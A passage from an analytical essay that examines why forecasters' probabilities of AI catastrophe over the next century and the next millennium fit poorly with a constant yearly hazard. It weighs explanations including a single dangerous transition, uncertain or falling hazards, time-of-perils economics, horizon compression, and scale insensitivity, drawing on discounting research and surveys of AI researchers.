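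Sozou assumed that the possible rates follow an exponential distribution, as *A hyperbolic decay of subjective probability of obtaining delayed rewards* explains. Low rates are then the most likely and higher ones become steadily less so. If k is the mean rate, the density of each possible rate h is (1/k)exp(−h/k). Multiplying this by the chance of survival at that rate, exp(−hT), and integrating over all h from zero to infinity gives

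S(T) = (1/k) ∫ exp(−h(T + 1/k)) dh = (1/k) / (T + 1/k) = 1/(1 + kT)

The average hazard at time T is then k/(1 + kT). It starts at k and falls to half that when T = 1/k. Ord explains this decline in Bayesian terms. The longer something survives, the more evidence there is against the higher rates, so an observer should lower their estimate of the danger even though the danger itself hasn't changed.

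Applying this kind of uncertainty to the survey lowers the thousand-year totals, but they remain well above the groups' forecasts. Matching each group's median for 2100 requires a k of 0.70% a year for the concerned group and 0.11% for the skeptics. The totals by 3023 are then 87% and 52%, down from 99.6% and 64% with constant known rates, while the forecasts are 40% and 30%.

It also doesn't bring the groups any closer in log-odds. With S(T) = 1/(1 + kT), the odds that the event has happened are kT. Lengthening the horizon from 77 years to 1,000 multiplies everyone's odds by 13, so the gap in log-odds stays at 1.88. In the survey, the concerned group's odds grew by a factor of only about 1.2 and the skeptics' by about 5.

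A lower ceiling requires a real possibility that the danger is almost zero. The same mathematics applies to discount rates, which economists use to convert future costs and benefits into present values. *Risk-Adjusted Gamma Discounting* (Weitzman 2009) shows that when the right rate is uncertain, the effective rate starts at the average of the possible rates and falls toward the lowest. Ord adds that, for hazards, the rate keeps falling indefinitely only if the true rate may be arbitrarily close to zero. If everyone is sure that the danger exceeds some minimum, however small, risk eventually accumulates at about that minimum rate.

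Suppose, then, that someone gives a 60% chance that AI poses practically no danger of these six outcomes and a 40% chance that it poses a constant yearly danger. If that danger is 2.7% a year, the cumulative probability is 35% by 2100 and just under 40% by 2200, much like the concerned group's answers. If it is 0.27% a year, the cumulative probability is 7.6% by 2100, 15% by 2200 and 37% by 3023, which roughly matches the skeptics' pattern.

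The equation here is P(T) = 0.4 × (1 − exp(−hT)), which is the same as the transition model with a 40% chance of a bad transition and a constant yearly chance that the transition arrives. We therefore can't tell from the survey answers whether the participants expected one dangerous transition or were unsure whether AI was a lasting danger.

These two beliefs would lead people to draw different conclusions from a century without harm. Someone who started with a 40% chance that AI poses a danger of 2.7% a year should lower that chance to about 4%. Someone who is waiting for a transition with a 40% chance of going badly should still put that chance at 40% if the transition hasn't come.

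Differences between people could produce the same decline as one person's uncertainty. Weitzman (2001), in *Gamma Discounting*, used a survey of 2,160 economists and found that even if each believed in a constant discount rate, the wide spread of their opinions would make the effective rate for society fall over time. But that result comes from averaging, and FRI published medians. If every skeptic had assumed a constant hazard, the same person would have given the median answer for both 2100 and 3023, and a median of 7.6% for 2100 would imply 64% for 3023. The actual median for 3023 was 30%, so at least some skeptics must have expected the hazard to fall.

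In *Gamma discounters are short-termist*, Gollier argues that no social preference within the standard theory of discounted expected utility generally supports Weitzman's method. This objection concerns how society should value money at different dates. It does not apply to averaging chances of survival over possible hazards, which requires only the ordinary rules of probability.

### A danger that people learn to manage

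Third, the danger may shrink because people get better at protecting themselves. The astronomer Carl Sagan thought that a civilization that develops powerful technology enters a "time of perils", in which it either learns to limit what it does or perishes. Toby Ord has taken up the idea and estimates the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six.

The concerned group's answers resemble a time of perils. They imply a 43% chance of a bad outcome per century before 2100, 4.6% in the following century and 0.2% per century after 2200. The skeptics' answers imply 10%, 13% and 3.4% for the same periods.

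Steady improvement in safety could produce numbers like these. For the concerned group, a hazard that starts at 1.2% a year and halves every 29 years gives a cumulative probability of 35% by 2100, which then levels off near 40%. For the skeptics, a hazard that starts at 0.12% a year and halves about every 225 years gives 7.6% by 2100 and 30% by 3023. Each curve has two adjustable numbers and matches only two answers, so the match is not evidence that anyone reasoned this way. If they did, the concerned group would have to expect safety to improve almost eight times as fast as the skeptics expect.

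Some economic theory predicts such an improvement. In a 2020 model, Aschenbrenner divided the economy into a sector that produces consumer goods and one that produces safety. Existential risk at time t is

δ(t) = δ × C(t)^ε × H(t)^(−β)

where C is the output of consumer goods, H is the output of safety, and δ, ε and β are constants. Risk rises with consumption and falls with safety. As people get richer, an extra unit of consumption adds less to their well-being and they have more to lose, so a rational society moves workers and research into safety. Risk can then rise for a while and later fall toward zero. Economists call this hump-shaped pattern a Kuznets curve, and some of them have proposed one for pollution.

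If risk falls fast enough, the area under the hazard curve stays finite and humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely. But Aschenbrenner found that an eventual catastrophe may be unavoidable if economic growth strongly raises risk and research brings rapidly diminishing returns.

Building on this argument, Philip Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue in the December 2024 version of their later paper that speeding up technology generally lowers the chance that a catastrophe ever happens, even if it raises the danger in the short run. Faster progress means less time at each dangerous level of technology, and it makes society rich enough to spend heavily on safety sooner. They make an exception for extreme policy failures. In the December 2025 version, they stress that standing still is not safe once a risky technology exists. That argument is strongest for state risks, where time spent in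 danger matters. It is less useful for a single AI transition, where the main question may be whether people are ready when it comes.

Clancy lists some evidence that rich societies put more effort into safety over time. Health has taken a growing share of research spending, and the cost of complying with major American health, safety and environmental regulations has risen sharply since 1970. These trends show that priorities can change, but not that the risk from AI will fall by a factor of hundreds.

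People who think existential risk is high today usually blame powerful new technology. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that the same reasoning suggests risk will rise, because future technology will be more powerful still. Anyone who expects a steep and lasting fall needs to explain what will cause it, and Thorstad finds the usual explanations inadequate.

One reason to expect risk to fall is that humanity will grow wiser. Thorstad accepts that institutions may become more patient or more united, but doubts that this could cut risk nearly enough. A large country already contains at least 5% of the world's people, so even a world government would have to protect at most twenty times as many. Another reason is that humans will settle other planets. That would protect against asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord puts all natural existential risk over the next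 century at only one in ten thousand. A few colonists on Mars would also be very unlikely to stop a hostile superintelligence that controlled the Earth.

Thorstad thinks the economic argument is among the best available, but he has several objections. Aschenbrenner's model makes consumption the source of danger, whereas the risks that worry most people come from technology itself. Safety research can also be dangerous, because a technology for deflecting asteroids away from the Earth could send one toward it. And the model assumes that society spends the ideal amount on safety, although each country has an incentive to leave the expense to others. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* suspected, but had not checked, that the model's conclusions rest mainly on the assumption that safety research reduces risk exponentially and fast.

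Among the explanations of the survey, these objections count most against the view that AI will remain dangerous and constant effort will contain it. If the danger lies in a single transition, risk can fall sharply afterward without centuries of excellent policy. Thorstad sets aside one argument of this kind, that AI could end the time of perils by putting civilization under the control of a single entity able to manage its risks. Anyone who expects a single transition still has to explain why it would happen only once. People may go on building new kinds of AI for centuries, and each could bring a new danger unless the first powerful systems, or the people who control them, prevent it.

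How far risk falls also affects how much we should spend on prevention now. Thorstad considers a policy that cuts this century's extinction risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%. If the danger lasts two centuries and then drops to 0.1% per century, the policy is worth about 16 centuries of human life at today's value. If the danger lasts 50 centuries, the policy is worth only a tenth of one century, because humanity is unlikely to survive long enough to benefit. The bad-outcome cluster includes many outcomes short of extinction, so we can't use the survey's rates directly in this calculation. But two people who agree on a thousand-year total could still disagree about the value of getting through this century if only one of them expects safety afterward.

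The same difference would appear over a longer horizon. If each group's implied rate for 2200 to 3023 continued for another 9,000 years, the concerned group's total would reach about 49% and the skeptics' about 97%. Starting from the published 40% and 30% gives 58% and 85%, with the skeptics overtaking the concerned group around the year 4200. On these assumptions, the groups gave similar answers for 3023 because that date happens to be close to when their forecasts cross. If both groups instead expect a single transition with a 40% chance of going badly, their totals would level off at 40% and stay equal over any longer horizon.

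## How people judge long stretches of time

The calculations so far assume that the participants had all thousand years in mind when they answered. If they treated a millennium as though it lasted three centuries, their totals would understate the danger they believed in. Converting those totals into yearly rates would then make it look as if they expected the danger to fade. This is horizon compression, in which a person perceives an interval as shorter than it is and judges the risk over the shorter interval.

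Compression explains the skeptics' total surprisingly well but explains the concerned group's poorly, and it can't make the two totals converge by itself.

### A thousand years at less than full length

Felt duration is how long an interval seems to someone thinking about it. Researchers often model it with a logarithm, as in *A hyperbolic decay of subjective probability of obtaining delayed rewards*:

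τ(D) = α ln(1 + βD)

Here D is the delay in calendar time, τ is the felt delay, α sets the units, and β controls how soon later years start to feel shorter. A year D years ahead feels 1/(1 + βD) times as long as the coming year. If β is 0.01 per year, a year a century from now feels half as long as the coming year, and a year nine centuries from now feels a tenth as long.

With that β, 77 years have a felt length of 0.57α and 1,000 years have one of 2.40α. The longer period is 13 times as long as the shorter one but feels only 4.2 times as long, so the 1,000 years count as about 320 years.

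Suppose a skeptic believes the danger never changes. Over the full thousand years, the skeptics' 7.6% for 2100 would grow to 64%. Over the felt period, it would grow to only 1 − 0.924^4.2, or 28%, close to the 30% the skeptics gave. Converting this skeptic's answers back into calendar rates would give 0.10% a year before 2100, 0.06% in the 22nd century and 0.02% after that. The danger would seem to fall by more than three-quarters, although the skeptic believes it is constant.

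The same compression would raise the concerned group's probability from 35% to 84%, more than twice their actual answer of 40%. To get 40%, they would have to feel that a thousand years is only 1.2 times as long as 77. In the logarithmic formula, β would then have to be so large that a moment 40 minutes from now would feel half as long as the present one.

Under constant hazards, the gap between the groups in log-odds grows as the horizon lengthens, and compressing time only limits that growth. Even if everyone ignored the horizon and repeated their answers for 2100, the gap would stay at 1.88 instead of shrinking to 0.44. Compression could therefore produce the agreement only if the concerned group compressed time far more than the skeptics did, or if something else also brought the answers closer together.

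### How long the future feels

Most of the evidence on felt duration comes from research on temporal discounting, the tendency to value a reward less the later it arrives. In the standard economic model, people discount at a constant rate, so each year of delay removes the same fraction of the remaining value. Real choices usually imply a rate that falls as the delay grows, which is called hyperbolic discounting. In one early experiment, people who had won $15 in a lottery wanted an extra $15 to wait three months, an annual rate of 277%, and an extra $45 to wait a year, a rate of 139%.

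Zauberman, Kim and colleagues (2009), in *Discounting Time and Time Discounting*, looked for the cause in people's sense of time. They asked participants to mark how long various future periods seemed on a 180-millimeter line running from "very short" to "very long". The distances participants marked grew more slowly than the periods themselves.

Kim and Zauberman (2009) had participants show how long a period felt by extending a line on a screen as far as they liked, because a line with a fixed end might compress the longer periods. For periods of 3 to 36 months, the formula that best fit the answers was T = 1.05 t^0.72, where t is the time in months and T the felt length. By this formula, three years feel about six times as long as three months, rather than twelve times. The researchers also asked how much a $75 gift certificate would have to be worth if it came after each of these delays.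 People's discount rate fell significantly in 6 of the 11 steps from one delay to the next when calculated with calendar time, but in only 2 when calculated with each person's own felt time.

Other experiments suggest that this sense of time is easy to disturb. In *Fragility of Time* (2007), people who were made more sensitive to time discounted the near future less and the far future more. In *Understanding Anticipatory Time Perception in Consumers' Time-Related Decisions* (Kim, 2010), men who had just looked at sexually arousing pictures felt that all future periods were longer.

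Kim also compared ways for people to report how long periods of up to 60 months feel. People compressed the longer periods when they answered by drawing a line or choosing a shade of gray, but not when they answered with a number. Kim's explanation is that people also lose sensitivity to large numbers, so the two distortions cancel out. Whatever the reason, the result makes this research harder to apply to forecasters, who read and write numbers.

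Agostino, Caetano and colleagues found contrary evidence in *Individual differences in long-range time representation*. They had 35 people judge periods of 3 to 36 months in the same way, and the average answers followed a straight line almost perfectly. According to the Psychonomic Society's summary of the experiment, *How long till today's cigarette will make me ill?*, 14 of the 35 judged time in proportion to the calendar, 12 stretched the longer periods and only 9 compressed them.

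Two years later, *Effect of Presentation Format on Judgment of Long-Range Time Intervals* (Agostino, Zana and colleagues, 2019) did find compression on average, with exponents of about 0.76 for periods such as "9 months". But a second group of participants, who judged the size of bare numbers such as "9", produced curves that were not significantly different, so people who see "9 months" may simply be judging the 9. A third group judged the time until events they expected in their own lives, such as a wedding, and compressed it much more, with an exponent of 0.58. Individuals again differed widely, which the averages don't show. The logarithmic formula fit best for only about 4% of individuals, and a straight line did about as well as a power curve.

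If we nevertheless extend these curves to a thousand years, starting from each group's median for 2100 and assuming a constant danger, we get the following totals.

| How time feels | 1,000 years compared with 77 | Skeptics by 3023 | Concerned by 3023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As on the calendar | 13 times as long | 64% | 99.6% |
| Exponent of 0.72 (Kim and Zauberman) | 6.3 times | 39% | 93% |
| Exponent of 0.58 (Agostino and colleagues, personal events) | 4.4 times | 30% | 85% |
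| Logarithm with β = 0.01 | 4.2 times | 28% | 84% |
| Survey answers | | 30% | 40% |

The exact match in the third row is a coincidence and shouldn't persuade anyone. The exponent comes from 19 students thinking about events in the next three years of their own lives. The delays in the experiments on felt time and discounting described here range from days to 25 years. Extending a curve from three years to a thousand stretches it more than 300-fold, with no data along the way.

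The wording of the horizon also has an effect, though probably a small one. Bröder and Krauß (2026), in *Nailing Down the Perceptual Explanation of the Date/Delay Effect in Temporal Discounting*, showed people a date and a number of days and asked which was sooner or later. A period tended to feel shorter when it was given as an end date instead of in days, by about 17% in one experiment and about 7% in another. If this holds over decades, "by 2100" feels like 64 to 72 years instead of 77. That would make "the next 1,000 years" seem longer by comparison, which would work slightly against compression.

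Asking each group how long a thousand years seems wouldn't show which group compresses time more, because ratings from different people don't share a common unit. In a small demonstration by Bröder and Krauß, people who rated "3 h and 50 min" on a scale from "very short" to "very long" gave it higher ratings than other people gave to two and a half days, apparently because each person judged the period against others of its own kind.

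### Intervals that count for more when divided

Discount rates can also fall with delay because people discount an interval less when it is whole than when it is divided into parts, regardless of when the interval starts. This is called subadditive discounting. Suppose someone would accept $90 now in place of $100 in six months, and would make the same trade for any other six months. To be consistent, they should accept $81 now in place of $100 in a year. If they hold out for $85, they discount the whole year less than its two halves combined. *Is Time-Discounting Hyperbolic or Subadditive?* (Read, 2001) found strong evidence of this effect in all three of its experiments, but no evidence that people become more patient about intervals that start later. *Subadditive versus hyperbolic discounting* (Read and Roelofsma, 2003) found the same effect when people named an equivalent amount instead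 of choosing between two offers, and also found weak evidence that people become more patient about later intervals.

Read's model discounts an interval from t₁ to t₂ by the factor

exp(−k(t₂ − t₁)^s)

where k sets the strength of discounting and s is between 0 and 1. The exponent compresses the length of the interval, wherever it begins. In the felt-time models, by contrast, a year shrinks because it is far away.

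The two kinds of compression predict different answers in the AI survey. If distance shrinks time, the 22nd century should seem shorter than the 77 years before it. With β at 0.01 and a constant danger, a skeptic who gave 7.6% for the years before 2100 would give about 5.5% for the century after. If only the length of the interval matters, the 22nd century should get a slightly higher probability than the years before 2100, because it is slightly longer. Choosing s to match the skeptics' answers for the first and last periods gives a prediction of 8% for the 22nd century, compared with the skeptics' median answer of 12%.

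Neither kind of compression can produce that figure, so the skeptics probably had some reason to think the 22nd century more dangerous than this one. They may, for example, have expected AI to gain power slowly. A tendency to underestimate long intervals could still explain much of the fall after 2200.

Subadditivity might also help explain why the skeptics' medians for the three periods add up to more than their published total. The sum would exceed the total if people gave each part of the thousand years more than its share of the whole, but this can also happen with medians when each person's answers are consistent. The concerned group's medians do not add up to more than its total.

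### When the arithmetic is hard

People may also respond weakly to long delays because the sums are difficult. *Complexity and Time* (Enke, Graeber and Oprea, 2024) tested this by giving 500 people two sets of choices. The first set had the usual choices between money sooner and money later, with delays of up to seven years. In the second, all the money came immediately, but participants had to work out what some of it was worth. An offer might be "$42 shrunk 12 times", with each shrinking taking away 4%. Twelve shrinkings stood in for a year of waiting.

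Neither impatience nor a feeling about how long a year is can affect the second kind of choice, yet people made almost the same errors. Their implied annual discount rate fell by 5.6 percentage points for each additional year of real delay, and by 4.8 points, or 86% as much, for every twelve steps of shrinking. They undervalued payments that had shrunk a few times and overvalued payments that had shrunk many times. People who did this more in one task also tended to do it more in the other, with a correlation of 0.34.

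The shrinking task requires the same calculation as survival under a constant hazard. A $50 payment that shrinks by 4% 84 times is worth $1.62, about 3% of the original. Likewise, something with a 4% chance of being destroyed each month has about a 3% chance of lasting seven years. A forecaster who made the same mistake as someone who overvalues the payment would overestimate the chance of survival and so underestimate the long-run risk.

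After each choice, another 645 people said how certain they were that it reflected what the later payment was worth to them. They expressed some doubt about three-quarters of their choices. When people had no doubt and gave the same answer to a repeated question, their discount rate declined only a tenth as much as in the remaining choices. Writing dates or payments as algebraic expressions, with a 25-second limit, made the decline steeper.

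These results weaken the case for felt time, since the errors appear even when no time passes, but not the case for horizon compression as a whole. For the AI survey, it makes little difference whether participants feel that a millennium is short or struggle to work out how a small yearly chance adds up over one, because either way they estimate too low a total probability.

### From the value of an event to its likelihood

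Temporal discounting concerns how much people value later outcomes. A person may care very little about a disaster in the year 2900 and still consider it as likely as one in 2090. Applying findings about value to judgments of probability is therefore an inference that needs separate evidence.

*A hyperbolic decay of subjective probability of obtaining delayed rewards* describes a study of 31 students at the University of Tokyo. After choosing between immediate and delayed payments, the students stated the probability that they would actually get the delayed money. The delays ran from one week to 25 years. For a one-year delay, the typical answer was about 60%. If the yearly hazard stayed constant, the probability would fall to 0.0003% after 25 years, while a hyperbola through the same one-year answer gives about 6%. A hyperbola fit the students' answers better than a constant hazard did,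 both as a group and individually.

So people's stated probabilities can respond weakly to long delays, much as their valuations do. The experiment doesn't show whether this is a mistake, since a hyperbola can also be the right answer for someone who is unsure of the hazard rate. But someone who is certain of the rate and perceives time logarithmically would give a curve of the same family. Putting felt time into the survival formula gives

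S(D) = exp(−kτ(D)) = 1/(1 + βD)^(kα)

where k is the constant hazard per unit of felt time. When kα equals 1, this is exactly the hyperbola that comes from uncertainty about the hazard.

The students whose stated probabilities fell fastest with delay also tended to be the most impatient, with a rank correlation of 0.47. But differences in how they weighed those probabilities did not explain their impatience. The researchers concluded that a delay probably lowers value and perceived likelihood through at least two separate processes, so findings about discounting can't be assumed to hold for forecasts. The experiment was also limited because the money was hypothetical and everyone answered about the delays in the same order, from shortest to longest.

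Construal-level theory holds that people think about distant events more abstractly than near ones, which might well change their predictions. But the experiments Kim cites for it found that people became less impatient for rewards when they thought abstractly, which is again a result about how people value rewards, not what they predict.

### How small chances add up

Studies of cumulative risk come closer to the survey question because they ask people for probabilities. A house with a 1% chance of flooding each year has a 26% chance of flooding at least once in 30 years. Risk also accumulates over years of using a contraceptive with a low yearly failure rate, and over many trips without a seat belt, even though the danger on any one trip is tiny.

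People generally underestimate such totals. But Fansher, Walls and colleagues (2025) review this research in *Narrative visualizations* and add that the average may combine many people who underestimate severely with others who overestimate slightly. *Communicating COVID-19 exposure risk with an interactive website counteracts risk misestimation* reports a similarly mixed result from a quiz on the risk of meeting someone with COVID-19 at events of various sizes. The average guess was only 2.5 percentage points too low, because large errors in both directions nearly canceled out. If the skeptics varied this much, a median of 30% could hide some answers that were much too low for the person's own beliefs and others that were too high.

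People judge cumulative risk better when the total is calculated for them. *Effects of Probabilistic Risk Situation Awareness Tool (RSAT)* describes a simulated navigation task in which novices had to find a way through storms. They made better decisions when they had an estimate of a route's total risk. The researchers who built the tool think it is probably impossible for people to estimate cumulative risk accurately without help.

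Explanations can also help. On the day before Thanksgiving in 2020, Fansher and colleagues showed some of their 1,592 participants, step by step, how a 4% infection rate could create a 40% risk at a dinner for ten. In a follow-up study, such explanations made people feel that they understood the figures, which increased their trust in them. But these sums are easy to get wrong. Adding ten chances of 4% gives 40%, but if the infections are independent, the chance that at least one guest is infected is 34%.

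That difference matters for the skeptics because different shortcuts lead to errors in opposite directions. Adding up a constant yearly risk of 0.10% a thousand times gives 100%, well above the correct total of about 63%. Someone who knows that risk accumulates but has only a vague sense of how fast might easily say 30%. The skeptics' median for the full thousand years fits the second error better.

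But the Forecasting Research Institute asked its participants directly for the probability in each period, rather than giving them a yearly rate to extend. A skeptic may have thought about the next two centuries, found them fairly dangerous, and then answered 20% for the remaining years without considering what that meant per year. In that case, the falling hazard comes from someone else dividing the answer by 823 years, not from a belief about AI or a failed calculation.

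### Forecasters who calculate

The results from undergraduates marking lines on a screen may not apply to the skeptics, most of whom were superforecasters and could easily have raised 0.999 to the thousandth power. The experiments by Enke and colleagues give this objection some support, since people who were sure of their answers and gave them consistently showed little of the usual pattern. If the skeptics did calculate, the falling hazard in their forecasts was probably deliberate, which makes reasons such as a single dangerous transition or improving safety more plausible.

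Even forecasters who are good at calculation can misjudge long stretches of time. They can extend a yearly rate with a calculator, but they still have to judge what the rate will be in 2700. If they choose a low rate because that century seems remote, their sense of distance has affected the forecast before they do any arithmetic. There is also no indication that participants took as much care with the long-term survey as with their estimates for 2100.

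The participants' low confidence in such distant forecasts is different from the doubt that went with weak responses to delay in the discounting experiments. Enke and colleagues measured people's doubt about their own choices and checked that it wasn't doubt about whether the money would arrive. A superforecaster can be deeply unsure what AI will do in the next thousand years and still be quite sure that 30% is the right way to express that uncertainty.

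## Probabilities that barely change when the horizon or the harm does

Someone who treats a thousand years as though it lasted three hundred still gives catastrophe a higher probability over that period than over this century. A cruder error is scale insensitivity, which means giving nearly the same answer when the length of time or the size of the harm in a question changes greatly. It is best known from studies of how people value things. In the most famous example, separate groups said how much they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 migratory birds, and the amounts barely differed.

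If forecasters treat time in the same way, they may give a thousand-year estimate by answering a question with no time period, such as "How dangerous is AI?" They could also give one number for AI disaster whether the question is about extinction or widespread misery.

### Three months or six

In early 2012 Syria's army was losing soldiers to defection and rebels were fighting in the capital, but President Bashar al-Assad still had well-armed supporters and powerful allies. The chance that his regime would fall within a day had to be far smaller than the chance that it would fall within two years. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman predicted that most forecasters would overlook this difference. A forecaster who found the evidence evenly balanced, for example, might put the chance at about 50% whatever the deadline. Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, who were running a large forecasting tournament,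 tested Kahneman's prediction by giving randomly chosen groups different deadlines.

| Forecasters | Within 3 months | Within 6 months | 6 months, if the monthly chance stayed constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary forecasters | 40% | 41% | 64% |
| Superforecasters | 15% | 24% | 28% |

The last column is calculated from the three-month answers. The ordinary forecasters' answers imply that if Assad survived the first three months, the chance of his falling in the next three was below 2%. That would be a strange view for a whole group to hold, though someone could believe it if, for instance, a decisive battle was about to begin. The superforecasters' answers put the same chance at about 11%, after 15% in the first three months.

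Nobody saw both deadlines, so the superforecasters could not have produced this result by adjusting one answer to fit the other. Many of them must have thought about other periods without prompting. The contrast was unusually sharp, though, since ordinary forecasters did respond to the deadline on other questions that Mellers and colleagues tested, but less than they should have. Tetlock (2015) recalled the two periods as six and twelve months in *Edge Master Class 2015*, a series of talks on forecasting, but the longer period is twice the shorter in either account.

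Nine of the eleven skeptics in the 2023 study were superforecasters, so this experiment is evidence against the simplest criticism, that they ignored the horizon. It is weaker evidence that they gave the horizon enough weight. Going from three months to six doubles the horizon once, while going from 77 years to a thousand doubles it nearly four times, and superforecasters earned their name by forecasting well at short range. Tetlock described them as about as good at assigning probabilities 400 days ahead as ordinary forecasters were at 80 days.

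Experts have made some much longer-range forecasts. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored predictions from 1988 and 1997 about which countries would acquire nuclear weapons and which borders would change over the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists did better than generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. The samples were small and the forecasters had little time to think, so the researchers present the results mainly as a reason to do better studies.

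Tetlock and colleagues explain time neglect by how forecasters form their estimates. Forecasters often start by judging how strongly something tends toward an outcome, such as how aggressive a government is. This judgment doesn't refer to any period of time, and it normally stays the same until forecasters see news that changes it. They turn it into a probability for the first period, then anchor on that number when estimating the later ones. Tetlock and colleagues give the example of someone who answers 50%, 60% and 60% for 5, 10 and 25 years. If the danger were constant, the second and third answers should be 75% and 97%.

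Forecasters can also raise the probability too fast as the horizon grows. Someone who answers 20%, 40% and 100% for one, two and five equal periods has done this, because a constant risk would give 20%, 36% and 67%. Either error can accidentally make a long-range forecast more accurate. If the first estimate is far too high, barely raising it limits the later error, and if it is far too low, raising it too fast may bring the later estimates closer to the right figure. A plausible probability for a thousand years therefore doesn't show that the forecaster reasoned well about that period.

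### Extinction with and without a deadline

The closest test on AI risk itself comes from AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI. In October 2023 it surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published at leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports that each respondent asked directly about extinction received a random one of three versions of the question. All three concerned "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The first asked for the chance that future AI advances would cause this, with no time limit. The second only added "within the next 100 years". The third had no time limit but named a particular cause, human inability to control future advanced AI.

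An earlier version of the paper, by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), gives the fullest statistics.

| Cause and time limit | Respondents | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances, no limit | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Future AI advances, next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| Human inability to control AI, no limit | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |

The medians with and without the deadline are the same. The means differ by 1.8 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 2.1 points calculated from the published standard deviations, so the true difference could be anywhere from zero to nearly four points. The share of respondents giving at least 10% fell by about six points, more than chance would normally produce in samples of this size, so the deadline probably had some effect. The median would not show a small effect if many people chose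 round numbers such as 5% and 10%, because a few people can move from one to the other without changing the middle answer.

These results have two possible explanations. Many respondents may have judged how dangerous AI seemed and given a number for that, paying little attention to the deadline. Or they may have noticed the deadline but thought it excluded very little risk, because if AI doesn't destroy or disempower humanity within a century, it probably never will. On the second reading, the mean answers imply that about 89% of the total risk falls in the next 100 years, though the margin of error allows anything from about three-quarters to all of it. That is a reasonable belief for someone who expects a single dangerous transition soon. The concerned group in the 2023 study answered similarly about a wider set of harms, placing 35 of its 40 percentage points before 2100.

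Since each respondent saw only one version, the survey can't show which explanation is right for any individual. Asking some people for the chance of extinction more than a hundred years from now would have helped. Someone who thought the danger would be over by then would give a very low figure, while someone who had ignored the deadline might well give 5% again.

The question about losing control is better evidence of insensitivity, because beliefs about timing can't explain the answers to it. If humanity dies out because people can't control advanced AI, then AI advances have caused its extinction. AI advances could also cause extinction in other ways, for example by helping someone build a weapon. The question about losing control therefore covers fewer cases, yet its mean answer was 3.2 percentage points higher, against a margin of error of about 2.3. A 2022 survey by the same organization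 found the same order, with a median of 10% for losing control and 5% for AI advances in general, though only about 150 people answered each version.

Tetlock describes a similar effect with floods. People can judge a flood that kills a thousand North Americans after an earthquake breaks a dam to be more likely than one that kills as many for any reason. The detailed version makes a better story, and people judge its probability by how good the story is. Tetlock treats this error, the insensitivity in valuation studies and the Syrian result as closely related. In each, people respond to the picture a question brings to mind and neglect how much the question covers. "Human inability to control" AI may bring to mind a more vivid picture than "future AI advances".

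Respondents also divided 100% among five possible long-run effects of AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, ranging from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The worst category had a median of 5% and a mean of 9%, although it should include other terrible outcomes as well as extinction. Grace and colleagues suggest that these answers may resemble the extinction answers because most people who considered extremely bad outcomes were thinking of extinction or permanent disempowerment. The answers would also be similar if respondents were insensitive to the size of the harm. This comparison is harder to interpret than the one between the three extinction questions, because dividing 100% among listed outcomes can itself change the answers.

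### Tasks, occupations and ways of asking for a date

Other parts of the survey show larger inconsistencies. AI Impacts asked one group when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked another group the same question about every occupation. The combined forecast reached 50% in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations.

An occupation is either a collection of tasks or a complex task, so machines that could do every task should be able to do every occupation. The dates respondents gave for the two should therefore be close, but they were more than 60 years apart in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The way the questions were asked may explain part of the gap. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about occupations, respondents had to estimate when machines could replace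 truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and to name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have made full automation seem harder. Some respondents may also have been thinking of when employers would adopt the machines, although the question told them to consider only what was feasible.

This inconsistency makes it harder to choose between the two explanations of the extinction answers. If the task date is right, most of the danger from very advanced AI could easily fall within a century, and a 100-year deadline should hardly matter. If the occupation date is right and a catastrophe requires full automation, nearly half of the danger comes after the deadline. The mean for the next 100 years should then have been between 8% and 9%, well below the 14.4% that respondents gave. A catastrophe could happen before full automation.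 But the researchers' expected dates change by 69 years with the wording, so we can't use them to show that the researchers considered the deadline.

Forecast dates also depend on how the question is asked. Some respondents received fixed years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and gave a probability for each. Others received fixed probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90% and gave the number of years until each. For machines able to do every task, the 50% point was 34 years away with fixed years and 17 years away with fixed probabilities. One possible cause of the difference is that people raise their probabilities too slowly as the years increase, which would delay the point at which they reach 50%. Grace and colleagues don't know which method is more accurate, so they give the two equal weight.

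An independent survey from 2019 found the same effect. Among 296 machine-learning researchers, timelines were 57% shorter when respondents gave years for fixed probabilities than when they gave probabilities for fixed years (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022, *Forecasting AI Progress*). Of the personal characteristics and survey features tested together, only this difference in method significantly predicted a respondent's timeline.

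FRI's long-term survey asked for both dates and probabilities, and the earlier model of a single transition combined them, using each group's date for AI displacing humans to predict its probabilities of a bad outcome. Suppose that asking for dates rather than probabilities halved the expected time until displacement, as it did with the AI researchers. Doubling the time until each group's date to correct for this lowers the model's prediction for the concerned group before 2100 from 36% to 28%, compared with an actual answer of 35%. The prediction for the skeptics over the full thousand years falls from 32% to 22%, compared with an actual answer of 30%. The answers could still reflect a single transition, but the model would fit them much less closely.

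### Famous estimates for different horizons

People sometimes look for scale insensitivity in published estimates of human extinction. In 1996 the philosopher John Leslie put the chance of extinction in the next five centuries at 30%. In 2003 the astronomer Martin Rees gave civilization no better than even odds of surviving the 21st century. Participants at a 2008 conference in Oxford gave a median of 19% for human extinction by 2100, and Toby Ord later put existential catastrophe at one in six over about a century. Leslie's figure for five centuries falls between these estimates for roughly one century, although at a constant rate it would amount to only about 7% per century.

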